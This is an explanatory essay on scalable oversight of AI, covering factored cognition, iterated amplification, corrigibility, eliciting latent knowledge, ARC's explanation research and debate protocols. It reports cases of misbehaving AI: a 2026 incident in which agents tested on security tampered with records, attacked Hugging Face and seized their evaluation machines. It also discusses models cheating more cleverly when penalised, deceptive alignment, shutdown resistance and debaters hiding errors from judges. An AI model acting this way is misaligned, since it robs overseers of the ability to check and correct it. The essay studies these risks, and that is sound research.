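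Wentworth thinks organisations lack good interfaces, which are ways of dividing a problem so that people can work on one part without knowing much about the others. Assembly lines and markets in interchangeable goods have good interfaces, so some problems can be divided. Finding a good division for a new problem is much harder. Anyone who could do it reliably would make a fortune, and Wentworth takes the fact that nobody has done so as strong evidence of the difficulty. A plan that depends on dividing every problem, and then each of its parts, can fail if a single part can't be divided.

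Ten engineers designing an instrument that contains a laser spend much of their time explaining things to one another, because the best solution to a problem with the laser may be a different algorithm, and a problem with a chip may disappear once someone realises that the customer wanted something else. If 100 engineers each spent a tenth as long on the project, nobody would understand enough to see these connections.

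Wentworth also worries that the messages reaching the top of a very large tree will be the most persuasive ones, which need not be the most accurate. Even if everyone means well, a worker far down might ignore the assigned question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to hear a certain argument. If the argument is persuasive enough, each worker above will pass it on. In a tree of a million workers where one in 10,000 does this, 100 such messages compete to reach the top.

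Defenders of factored cognition have several replies. One is that economists attribute much of the waste in organisations to people wanting different things, and copies of a model trained only to do its task would not have that problem. Wentworth answers that coordination is difficult even among people with a shared goal. Prices, for example, would still help them find out what a resource is worth to someone else.

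A better reply is that copies of a model can share a method. A company has to teach every new employee how it divides work, whereas developers could design an elaborate procedure once and have every copy follow it. Wentworth accepts this point and adds that if the plan depends on such procedures, researchers should be testing them on people now.

At least one supporter had predicted before the relay began that ten minutes would be too short for the harder problems. The relay also had far fewer workers than amplification would simulate. If each worker can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds of amplification approximate a tree of $2^{100}$ workers, or about $10^{30}$, and we may learn little about what such a tree could do from a relay of a few dozen programmers. But organisations usually get worse as they grow, and Wentworth wants a reason to expect that trend to reverse at enormous sizes.

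Christiano and colleagues reply, more modestly, that the division doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of a model do even 10% better than one, the next model can learn from them. The copies can also work one after another, which suits problems that people can't work on in parallel. However, every round has to produce a further gain, and a part of the problem that can't be divided at all provides none.

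Some of the relay's difficulties would be much smaller for AI workers. A person who thinks about one problem for years also works in small steps, but remembers why they took the earlier ones, while a new worker has only the notes. Reading ten pages of notes took a relay player's whole ten-minute turn. A current model can read them in seconds and work for much longer than ten minutes.

Letting workers read and do more makes the group more capable, but its work becomes somewhat harder to check because each worker produces larger pieces. Developers who want a capable group therefore have a reason to give each worker plenty of context, even though overseers have a reason to keep the pieces small enough to judge. Wentworth's objection is strongest against a tree of workers that has to be both capable and easy to check.

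### Can checking divide when discovery does not?

A mathematician may find a proof through an insight that nobody could have planned in parts, and a referee can still check the proof line by line. If most important work were like this, factored evaluation could succeed even if Wentworth is right about discovery.

The film reviews are a reason not to generalise from proofs. A written proof is supposed to contain everything the referee needs, but an argument about a film, a city's transport or a company's strategy can mislead by leaving something out, and a judge who sees only one step is unlikely to notice. If the argument is long enough, even a very capable honest expert may be unable to help. *Debate update* describes flawed arguments in which neither side knows where the flaw is, a problem that matters most for debate.

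Researchers can also study checking without restricting what people see. In a sandwiching experiment, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get good answers from the model by any method they like. The researchers then use the experts' knowledge only to score the result.

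*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) reports an experiment of this kind on two sets of hard questions. Participants used the simplest possible method, chatting with an unreliable model and deciding what to believe. This worked imperfectly but surprisingly well. The researchers kept the model fixed, although a full version of the test would allow further training. Keeping it fixed rules out many methods of oversight, so a success under this limit is nearly as convincing as one without it.

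Wentworth expected such experiments to go badly. He compared them to a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve working with a lawyer who knows the law, who together usually write a worse contract than an owner with legal training would. The 2022 result suggests that people can get useful knowledge from a model that knows more than they do, but it doesn't refute Wentworth, because a method can work surprisingly well and still fall short of an expert. It is also only indirect evidence for factored cognition, because nobody had to split the questions and the assistant was just unreliable, while Ought's malicious experts were trying to deceive the judge.

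### Steps, critics and subagents

Process supervision is one new way to test, with current AI systems, whether people can check the parts of a hard question. Raters or models score each step of a model's reasoning, as well as or instead of its final answer. This is factored evaluation applied during training, and it has the same weakness. If raters can't see that a step depends on missing evidence, training will reward steps that merely look sound.

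Model-assisted checking could address that weakness. A second model reads the whole text and shows the judge where an argument fails. Ought's opposing experts could only quote, so they could not write that the review contains no mention of the characters being at school. A critic model could, which would give the judge one specific point to verify. The judge would still need protection against critics that report nonexistent faults or omit real ones.

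*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) argues that the field has lacked a common measure for comparing such methods, and that earlier experiments, particularly those on debate, do not generalise to other methods. It proposes the agent score difference, which measures how much an oversight method favours truth-telling over deception. For example, a hypothetical method that gives honest answers an average score of 0.7 and deceptive answers 0.5 would be better at oversight than one that gives both 0.9. The benchmark's demonstration covers only debate, but researchers could use the same measure to test whether splitting an argument into steps increases the difference.

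AI agents that delegate to subagents look more like amplification than anything Ought could build in 2019. A lead agent divides a programming job, hands out the parts and combines the results. If such a group can finish jobs that a single agent can't finish with the same amount of compute, that supports the claim about ability and counts against Wentworth's view that good divisions are very hard to find.

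When a lead AI agent splits a programming task among subagents, that is not yet evidence that people can check the parts. The lead agent chooses the split for its own convenience, a subagent may read thousands of lines of code before it replies, and the user usually judges the finished program by running it. A proper test would plant faults in some of the subagents' work and compare how many faults two groups of people found. One group would check the parts, and the other would spend the same time on the finished product. The test would also have to include faults that are invisible within any single part, because Ought's judges missed faults of that kind.

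## Would each newly trained model stay aligned?

In every round of iterated amplification, alignment has to survive twice: when the overseer gets its AI helpers, and when developers train the next model. Suppose each round has a chance $\varepsilon$ of losing alignment, the rounds are independent, and nothing later restores what a round has lost. The chance that the series is still aligned after $n$ rounds is then

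$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \approx e^{-\varepsilon n}.$$

If each round of training has a 1% chance of losing alignment, alignment has a 94% chance of lasting six rounds but only a 37% chance of lasting 100. For a 90% chance of it lasting 100 rounds, developers would have to reduce the risk per round to about 0.1%.

Nobody knows how many rounds the method would need. Developers could plan fewer, but then each model would have to improve more on the one before, which would make it harder for the overseer to check. The total risk also depends on whether the rounds are independent. If every possible loss of alignment came from a single flaw, present or absent from the start, 100 rounds would be hardly riskier than one. But $\varepsilon$ might rise from round to round as the models get better at hiding things.

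A series of models can lose alignment gradually, with each model learning a slightly distorted version of the previous one's aims. It can also lose alignment all at once, if training produces a model with a different goal and the overseer doesn't notice. Christiano's best-known reply is mainly about gradual loss.

### Corrigibility as the property to preserve

In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Zhu considers a well-meaning assistant that delegates its work to another, which delegates to a third, and so on. He accepts that an assistant 100 layers down would probably have an extremely distorted idea of what the person at the top cares about. Christiano therefore aims to preserve corrigibility rather than a detailed picture of anyone's wishes. Corrigibility is a system's disposition to help its operators correct it, including correcting its mistakes about what they want. Zhu describes it as alignment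 plus extreme caution about whether one is aligned and cautious enough. If a corrigible assistant isn't sure whether its overseer would approve of something, it asks.

Christiano has two intuitions about why corrigibility might last when other properties would not. One is that corrigibility has a simple core, so people could teach it to a powerful system even if human values are too complicated to teach. The other is that a somewhat corrigible system will want to become more corrigible. Zhu compares such a system to a person who cares about the truth and knows they have blind spots. That person looks for their own errors and gets better at finding them, so their beliefs tend to improve even if they start out quite wrong.

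A toy model shows how much depends on this second intuition. Let $d_n$ be the distortion in the $n$-th model. Each round adds one new unit of distortion and multiplies the old distortion by a factor $a$:

$$d_{n+1} = a\,d_n + 1.$$

If $a = 1$, errors add up, and the distortion after 100 rounds is 100 units. If each model removes a fifth of the distortion it inherits ($a = 0.8$), the total never exceeds 5 units. But if each model makes the inherited distortion 5% worse ($a = 1.05$), the total after 100 rounds is about 2,600 units. Christiano is betting that $a$ is below 1 for any system that starts out corrigible enough. Zhu also describes a threshold that a system has to cross before it wants to become more cautious, and there is no reason to expect any repair below that threshold.

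The FAQ acknowledges that this reasoning is informal. Christiano considered a deeper understanding of corrigibility one of the most important research directions for his agenda. He agreed that corrigibility might not be safely learnable, or might not correct itself, and said that in that case he would be far more pessimistic about the entire agenda.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky's 2018 post, *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, criticizes the training step as well as the amplification step. He granted that an exact imitation of a decent person would be as trustworthy as that person. But exact imitation would take a great deal of computation, and Christiano did not seem to be relying on it. Yudkowsky could not tell how quickly alignment would degrade as the imitation became less exact. Nobody had then, or has since, offered an argument for any particular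 value of $\varepsilon$ in the formula above.

He also thought Christiano underestimated how hard it is to get a system that does some task X and only X. It is much harder to measure whether a model does nothing else than whether it does X, because a model that does X to serve another goal produces the same outputs as one that has no other goal. If the starting model has an extra tendency of this kind, the overseer built from copies of it has the tendency too.

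Corrigibility is supposed to fix such remaining problems, but Yudkowsky doubts that it would. He has long thought that deferring to operators is unnatural for a capable planner. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, since it can't fetch coffee when it is off. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, so a system that plans well will tend to resist correction unless something specifically stops it.

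Yudkowsky and Christiano seem to have different errors in mind. An assistant that wants to help, but misjudges how much detail its operator likes in a report, will welcome correction. It shares the operator's goal but misunderstands it, and in this case $a$ could well be below 1. An assistant that also wants high ratings for their own sake has some reason to hide that goal, because correction would remove it. Whether it repairs itself depends on which motive is stronger when they conflict, and neither side had a way to predict that for a trained network.

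### Knowing why a model did something

Christiano's second defence was to have a stronger overseer inspect each new model. If training produces a model with a different goal 10% of the time, and the overseer misses 10% of such models, the chance of an undetected failure is 1% per round, which gives the 37% chance above of staying aligned for 100 rounds. For that chance to reach 90%, the overseer could miss only about 1% of such models.

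In 2016 Christiano described an obstacle he called the informed oversight problem. An overseer that is generally more capable than a model may still be unable to evaluate a particular piece of the model's work, because it lacks information the model had when producing it. His example is plagiarism. Suppose a developer trains a model to write original stories, and the model copies an obscure story and changes a few names. The overseer may be a better writer, but without knowing which story the model copied, it would have to search everything ever published to catch the copying. The problem is starker in arithmetic, where a child with a calculator can multiply two large primes and know the factors of the result, while a mathematician who sees only the result may have no practical way to find them.

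Being smarter is therefore not enough. The overseer also has to learn the model's real reasons.

A model with a goal other than the intended one can get through training by deceptive alignment, which requires foresight. But if its goal is simply a high score, it doesn't need to plan ahead, because everything it does to get one counts as success in training. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that developers currently train agents to get as much reward as they can, and that this could motivate the agents to undermine human control and cover their tracks. He had long considered this possible in theory, and he thinks recent incidents have shown that it is more than a theoretical possibility.

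The incident Christiano has discussed most took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on computer security and the agents cheated to get a good result. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports his account that the agents tampered with records and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ended up in control of the computers running their own evaluation. According to a summary published with his lectures, Christiano thinks the events followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. The summary adds that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

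That last observation counts against the corrigibility argument because correction made a fault harder to see. But no amplified overseer audited these agents' reasoning during training, so the incident doesn't directly test Christiano's scheme. It does show what the distillation step has to prevent, since that step also relies on reward training.

People also disagree about what a model that wants high scores would do. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, agrees that taking over the grading process can be the best option for a model with a hard enough task, and that this could escalate. But he says it could stop early if the model got its reward and lost interest in controlling anything else, if the risks deterred it, or if people noticed in time. He suspects that many people reject Christiano's conclusion because they don't believe such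 an incident could become impossible to recover from.

### The SmartVault

By the time of Zhu's FAQ, Christiano was working mainly on getting comprehensible descriptions of a model's thinking. He left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit for theoretical alignment research. That December, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which treats this problem separately from the rest of amplification. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, means getting a model to report what it knows when the overseer can't check the report.

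Their example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with cameras and a large number of mechanical devices. The devices are too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system does it in three steps:

1. A network called the predictor takes the current camera images and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the cameras will show afterwards.
2. A search procedure tries many sequences of actions.
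3. People look at the predicted video for each sequence and choose one in which the diamond is still there at the end.

This goes wrong if some sequence of actions lets a thief take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would still appear to show the diamond in place. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor probably had to represent the thief and the photograph in its internal activations. Those activations would then contain information about the theft that the people choosing the actions don't have.

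The obvious remedy is to train a second network, the reporter, that reads the predictor's activations $z$ and answers a question $q$, such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People write down answers for cases they understand, and gradient descent fits the reporter to those answers. But two different kinds of reporter fit them equally well. A direct translator finds the part of $z$ that represents the diamond and bases its answer on that. A human simulator uses $z$ to work out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

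| What happens | What a person watching would say | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | The diamond is there | There | There |
| A thief takes the diamond in view of the camera | It is gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it and leaves a photograph | It is there | Gone | There |

If the training data contains only cases like the first two rows, the loss does not favour the translator. If a case like the third gets in by accident, a person will label it wrongly, and training will penalise the translator for answering correctly.

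ARC studies such problems as a game between a builder and a breaker, though one researcher often plays both parts. The builder proposes a training method. The breaker describes a possible world and predictor for which the method would still produce a human simulator. This case doesn't have to be likely, only consistent with what we know. The builder then has to change the method or propose a new one. The approach follows from Christiano's old demand for methods that work in the least convenient world, and it is fast because researchers can reject an idea without running an experiment.

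One of the builder's first proposals is close to amplification. AI assistants help people investigate the vault so that they can label harder cases correctly, including many with photographs. The breaker replies that the reporter can learn to simulate a person with those assistants. It will then give the same answers as such a team, including the wrong ones. The team will get some cases wrong unless it can discover everything the predictor knows, and gradient descent may find facts about the world that no team of people and assistants would reach by doing science.

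The builder might instead penalise reporters that use a lot of computation, since simulating a person's whole train of thought seems to require more than looking up one fact. But the computation needed to simulate a person stays about the same as the predictor grows, while an enormous predictor could represent the world in such an alien way that translating from it would take more computation than simulating a person, and the penalty would then favour the simulator.

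In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for new ideas. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but it awarded the prizes for promising directions that each still had a known counterexample. The problem remains open in the worst case that ARC cares about.

Ordinary cases look more hopeful. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic mistakes whenever a question contained the name "Bob". They then fitted linear probes to the models' activations on questions without "Bob". On questions with "Bob", the best probes closed 89% of the gap between the models' false answers and their truthful ones, and 75% on questions harder than those used for fitting. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it, and found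 several techniques that help an auditor guess the fact. The researchers in both experiments knew the hidden facts because they had put them there or had the correct answers. Nobody has a way to score a method on the difficult case in ELK, where no person could have supplied the answer.

### Explanations that don't come from the model

ARC next tried to explain the network's behaviour from its parameters instead of relying on labelled answers. A mathematical proof would be ideal but seems out of reach for large networks. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Eric Neyman and Xu proposed weaker explanations called heuristic arguments. These start with an estimate that assumes quantities are unrelated, and revise it whenever someone points out a relation.

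Number theorists already reason this way about twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. A number near one million is prime with probability about $1/\ln(10^6)$, or 7.2%. If $n$ and $n+2$ were unrelated, both would be prime about 0.52% of the time. But if $n$ is odd then so is $n+2$, which doubles the estimate to 1.05%. Accounting for divisibility by 3 lowers it to 0.79%, and after similar corrections for all larger primes it is about 0.69%. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, but the estimate closely matches actual counts. ARC wants a general procedure that does the same for a neural network, treating the parts of the network as unrelated until it finds a reason not to.

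In the SmartVault, such an explanation could expose the photograph without any labels. The researchers would explain that the predictor normally predicts an image of a diamond because a diamond sits in the vault and reflects light into the camera. If it predicts the same image in a new case but this explanation no longer accounts for the prediction, the system raises an alarm. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. It checks whether the image appears for the usual reason, not whether the diamond is there, so a harmless but unusual event could also set off the alarm.

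The whole programme assumes that explanations exist. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested a "no-coincidence principle", according to which any outrageous-looking coincidence in mathematics has a reason. In 2025 ARC published a precise version for computer circuits. Take a reversible circuit that turns strings of $3n$ bits into other strings of $3n$ bits. Of the possible inputs, $2^{2n}$ end in $n$ zeros, and a random circuit would give each of them an output ending in $n$ zeros with probability $2^{-n}$. We would therefore expect

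$$2^{2n} \times 2^{-n} = 2^n$$

inputs that end in $n$ zeros and have outputs that do too. With $n = 10$ that is about 1,000 inputs. If a circuit has none at all, that is an astonishing coincidence. ARC conjectures that every such circuit has a reasonably short explanation that a computer can check quickly, and that for at least 99% of random circuits no explanation would pass the check. In an August 2026 talk, Christiano (2026), in *Explaining computational phenomena*, went further and argued from the history of mathematics that people might be able to find such explanations efficiently. A conjecture about existence would be little use to a developer without that.

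### Estimating behaviour without running the network

In 2025 ARC set itself the more concrete goal of estimating a network's behavior from its structure at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. Developers usually estimate how often a network misbehaves by running it on random inputs and counting the failures. Halving the error of that estimate takes four times as many runs, and the method works poorly for rare events. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a million, a million random tests have a 37% chance of missing it.

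For example, suppose an artificial neuron's input $x$ follows a standard bell curve, and the neuron outputs $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Calculus gives the average output as $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399, without running the neuron, while averaging 10,000 random runs would leave an error of around 0.006. In a deep network, each layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs, which no longer follow independent bell curves. ARC's method carries an approximate description of their joint distribution from layer to layer and adds correction terms for the most important dependencies.

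For wide networks with random parameters, the method needs less computation than sampling to reach a given accuracy. This is progress on a problem that had looked purely philosophical, and it is ARC's first such success. In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC compared ways of estimating the chance of very rare outputs from small language models. Their method based on the models' internal activations beat plain sampling, but a form of sampling that searches for the inputs producing those outputs beat both.

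But a random network has learned nothing, so it has no goals to find. Training creates the dependencies that the method has to discover, and ARC acknowledges that trained networks are the hard part. In January 2026 it released AlgZoo, a collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each, as a test for methods of this kind. One network has 432 parameters and picks out the second-largest of ten numbers. ARC could explain much smaller versions, but it presented this one as an open challenge. Frontier language models have many billions of parameters. ARC hopes to build the explanation during training instead of reconstructing it afterwards, but it has not shown that this works even for small networks.

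If it worked, it would fill the gap in the induction, because the overseer could estimate the chance that a new model would ever do something catastrophic without trusting the model's account of itself. Christiano said in August that explaining complex behaviour in neural networks would be a major advance in alignment. The work he presented then was preliminary and dealt with simple computational systems.

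### Where Christiano stood in November 2026

Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September 2026 and remained head of ARC. From 9 to 11 November he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, a public AI safety series hosted by the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026) lists one evening each on alignment, oversight of self-improving AI, and governance. Christiano opened by claiming that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He means that AI systems pursuing goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that people who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. He called current alignment fixes promising but partial, and said that developers may have to slow down or stop.

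He has given several probabilities, which are easy to confuse because they concern different events. He gave some in the September statement and the lectures, and others a few days later to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*.

| Date | Event | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| September | Catastrophic loss of control within one year | 4% |
| September | The same within three years | 15% |
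| November | Takeover, if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can | About 50% |
| November | Takeover within one year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| November | Superintelligence within one year, if developers don't slow down | Perhaps one in three |

He describes all of these as subjective opinions without a model behind them. His estimate for the coming year may not have risen much over the autumn, since 4% is already nearer to 10% than to 1% in ratio terms. But he did say his views on speed had changed. According to Infobae, he thought in September that a sustained acceleration of AI progress was about as likely as not, and by November he put it at around two thirds. One reason was the amount of new mathematics that AI systems produced in October. Another was a finding by Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that the pace of progress had roughly doubled over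 the previous 6 to 12 months. METR based this partly on private data it could not publish, so outsiders can't check it.

In 2023 Christiano told Patel, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, that there was a 15% chance that by 2030 there would be AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's entire energy output. He was then working on an early form of the heuristic arguments, which he hoped could solve alignment by explaining what models do. This kind of theoretical research takes years, and he now thinks there may not be many years left.

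In October, Paul Christiano put ARC's chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%, the Canadian news site BetaKit reported in *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. He expects training on human feedback, which he helped to invent, to break down at some point. He also expects that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will have to use AI systems to review other AI systems. Iterated amplification was designed for that situation, but he no longer presents any one method as the likely answer. According to Patel's summary of the November interview, he gives no current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

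Rob Wiblin, who introduced Christiano's lectures on the 80,000 Hours podcast, described ARC's research as a "theoretical backup plan" in case today's methods fail completely. The description fits a project that its director gives roughly a one-in-ten chance of success. Christiano told reporters in October that unless politics slows AI progress, he doubts he will be doing any relevant research in five to ten years.

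## Can debate between AI systems do the same job?

An overseer can be more capable than the model it checks and still miss a flaw, because the model has information the overseer lacks. Debate gives the job of finding the flaw to a second AI system that knows as much as the first. The two systems argue before a weaker judge, who only has to decide which of them argued better. Irving, Christiano and Amodei came across the method while trying to understand amplification, and proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

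### The rules

The simplest version is a game:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. A judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who said the most useful true thing.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and training adjusts each of them to win as often as possible.

The debaters can be two copies of one model, which improves by playing against itself. After training, developers can ask the model for its answer without holding a debate.

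Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge favours Bob until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks, and if Alice has no answer to that, he wins. The judge can decide without already knowing about passport services or comparing every beach and weather forecast.

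Irving and colleagues' central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If they are right, each debater's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Each debater chooses its own answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood as a lawyer with a guilty client might.

Debate saves the judge the most work when an argument has a huge number of steps. Suppose Alice says there are 78,499 primes below one million, which is one too many. The judge can't test a million numbers, so the rules require Alice to split her total. She says 41,538 are below 500,000 and 36,961 are above it. The judge checks that the two figures add up, and Bob points to the second as the false one. Alice has to split that figure too, and Bob again points to the false part. After 20 splits, Alice is defending a claim about a single number, perhaps that 999,997 is prime. The judge finds that it equals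 757 × 1,321, so Bob wins.

If Alice had given the true total, Bob could have pointed to any half at each split without reaching a false claim. Doubling the range adds only one more split. But to win against a lie, Bob has to know which half contains it, so he must be able to count primes himself.

### What perfect debaters could prove

Irving and colleagues measured the power of debate by replacing the human judge with a program $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The set of questions $H$ can settle depends on who speaks first.

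| Who speaks before the judge decides | When the answer is yes | Questions the judge can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $H(q)$ | P |
| One expert, who offers a proof $x$ | $\exists x\; H(q,x)$ | NP |
| Alice, then Bob | $\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q,x,y)$ | $\Sigma_2$P |
| Alice and Bob, for polynomially many turns | $\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots H(q,x_0,x_1,\ldots)$ | PSPACE |

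The third row means "Alice can make a statement $x$ such that, whatever Bob replies, the judge says yes". NP contains the questions where a yes answer has a proof that the judge can check quickly. PSPACE contains every question that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it ran. One example is the question of which side wins from a given position in Go, if the rules limit the number of turns. Two perfect players can settle this by playing the game out while a beginner counts the score. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

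The theorem holds only under optimal play, where both debaters find the best possible statement at every turn, however much computation that takes, and no real system can do this. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and hoped that nearly optimal debaters would be nearly honest, but they had no solid argument for that. They also worried that training might alternate between honesty and lying. If both debaters became honest, they might lose their skill at exposing lies for lack of practice, and one could then start lying again and win for a while. Human judges are also more fallible than $H$ and may stick to a false belief whatever the honest debater tells them.

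Amplification has the same theoretical reach as debate, because PSPACE is also the set of questions that a computer can answer by recursion of polynomial depth, in which each question leads to subquestions. The main difference is that ordinary amplification relies on a person to think of the subquestions that expose the weak point in an answer, while in debate an opponent learns to find them. An amplification tree needs about ten layers to choose the best of 1,000 holiday destinations by comparing pairs, whereas in debate Bob only needs to name a better place than Alice did. Irving and colleagues noted that amplification could gain the same advantage by training an adversary to write the subquestions.

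### Recursive reward modelling

DeepMind published another method related to amplification in the same year. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) starts with an agent $A_1$ that learns from a reward model trained on a person's feedback. $A_1$ then helps the person give feedback to train a more capable agent $A_2$, and in general $A_{k-1}$ helps to evaluate $A_k$.

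If the goal is an agent that writes fantasy novels, reading every draft would take a person far too long. AI assistants could summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and comment on the prose. Each job is easier than writing a novel, and people can train the assistants by the same method.

The method depends on evaluation being easier than production and on the list of checks being complete. If no assistant checks whether the plot makes sense, the novelist agent can earn a high reward with a plot that doesn't. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose the list while another looks for omissions. They leave open whether one agent's mistakes would cause larger mistakes in the next, and they explicitly do not present their research direction as a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out.

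DeepMind researchers describe recursive reward modelling as iterated amplification with a learned reward in place of imitation. Christiano agreed that it fits, since he counts any training method that alternates amplification with distillation as iterated amplification, whether or not the amplification step splits a task into parts. He understood that the researchers had reached their version mostly independently. Debate doesn't alternate these two steps, at least on the surface, but he and Irving thought that debate and amplification would probably either both work or both fail.

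### Errors that neither side can find

Experiments with human debaters gave one reason to expect them to fail together. For *Debate update*, Elizabeth Barnes and Christiano had people argue about physics problems, such as how a floating iceberg or a ball on a string behaves. The dishonest debaters found several ways to cheat, and the researchers changed the rules to stop most of them. For example, they introduced cross-examination to stop a debater from reinterpreting a vague statement later. The opponent can question a saved copy of the debater, which has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute and so can't tailor its answers.

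They found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which contain a fatal error that neither debater can locate. Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so the honest debater says that it has smaller factors. The dishonest debater says that it has none. Any such factors would include one no larger than the number's square root, so the dishonest debater picks some $X$ below that point and makes two claims:

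- No factor is smaller than $X$.
- No factor lies between $X$ and the square root.

One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without making progress on factoring the number, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time. Splitting the ranges further doesn't help. Meanwhile, the dishonest debater can claim that the honest side's proof that the test works also has a mistake somewhere.

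Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. It worried them more that dishonest debaters could do something similar on every physics question in their experiments. The debater picks a subclaim that sounds reasonable and has about an even chance of being true if the final answer is wrong, then builds the argument on it and repeats. If the subclaims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about 0.1%. The argument almost certainly contains an error, but the debater who built it doesn't know where.

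Checking steps at random doesn't help much. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks 20 of them has a 2% chance of finding it. The other 98% of the time, every step the judge checks is right, just as it would be in an honest argument. To have a 90% chance of finding the false step, the judge has to check 900.

This greatly weakens the theorem about PSPACE. If the debaters themselves are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. These are roughly the claims for which the honest side could write out a complete proof for a checker that can use random numbers, which would make the debate unnecessary. Barnes and Christiano thought the same limit might apply to iterated amplification, and that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments short enough to check this way.

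### Protocols for debaters with limited computation

Theorists have since looked for rules under which an honest debater with limited computation can win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes games in which the debater arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected score, even when its computing time is limited and its dishonest opponent has exponentially more.

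The drawback is that the honest debater must write out its whole argument in steps that a person could judge. For a large piece of software, that would mean documenting how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this can be impossible in practice even when the model's own reasoning is short. If the human-readable version takes the cube of the model's number of steps, a computation of a million steps becomes an argument of $10^{18}$ steps.

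*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to splitting arguments but gives the two sides different jobs. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim.

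Alice now has to find an error in Bob's probabilities, whereas in the original game Bob had to find Alice's error. In the RSA-2048 example, Bob can give each of the two claims a probability of about 50%, which is too low to support Alice's conclusion. To beat him, Alice would have to know which range contains a factor, and she doesn't. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth, and that he doesn't need much more computation than she uses. An honest estimator therefore wins on average against a false argument, even an obfuscated one.

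An honest prover has a harder task, because Bob can also attack a true argument by giving low probabilities to many of its subclaims. The proof that an honest prover can win applies only if she can find a stable way to split the problem, so that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities don't change the conclusion's probability much. Suppose a conclusion requires 1,000 independent subclaims to be true. It has a 90% chance of being true if each subclaim has a probability of 99.99%, but only a 37% chance if each has a probability of 99.9%. The protocol rejects arguments this sensitive to small changes even when they are correct, so it gives up some usefulness for safety.

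The other assumptions are also substantial. The main results cover yes-or-no questions whose correct answer has a checkable proof, whichever answer it is, and they use human judgments on the smallest questions as the standard of truth. An early version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability by conditional probabilities. Three researchers found and corrected the mistake, and later joined as co-authors. The earlier error is a good reason to wait for more scrutiny before relying on the corrected version.

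### Judges who lack facts and judges who lack skill

Irving and colleagues' only formal experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of each picture. When those pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate, an honest player and a liar each committed to a digit and took turns revealing pixels, and the honest player won 88.9% of the time. When the liar didn't have to commit to a false digit in advance, the honest player won 74.4% of the time. Neither player could lie about what a pixel showed, which made the judge's task much easier than judging an argument in words.

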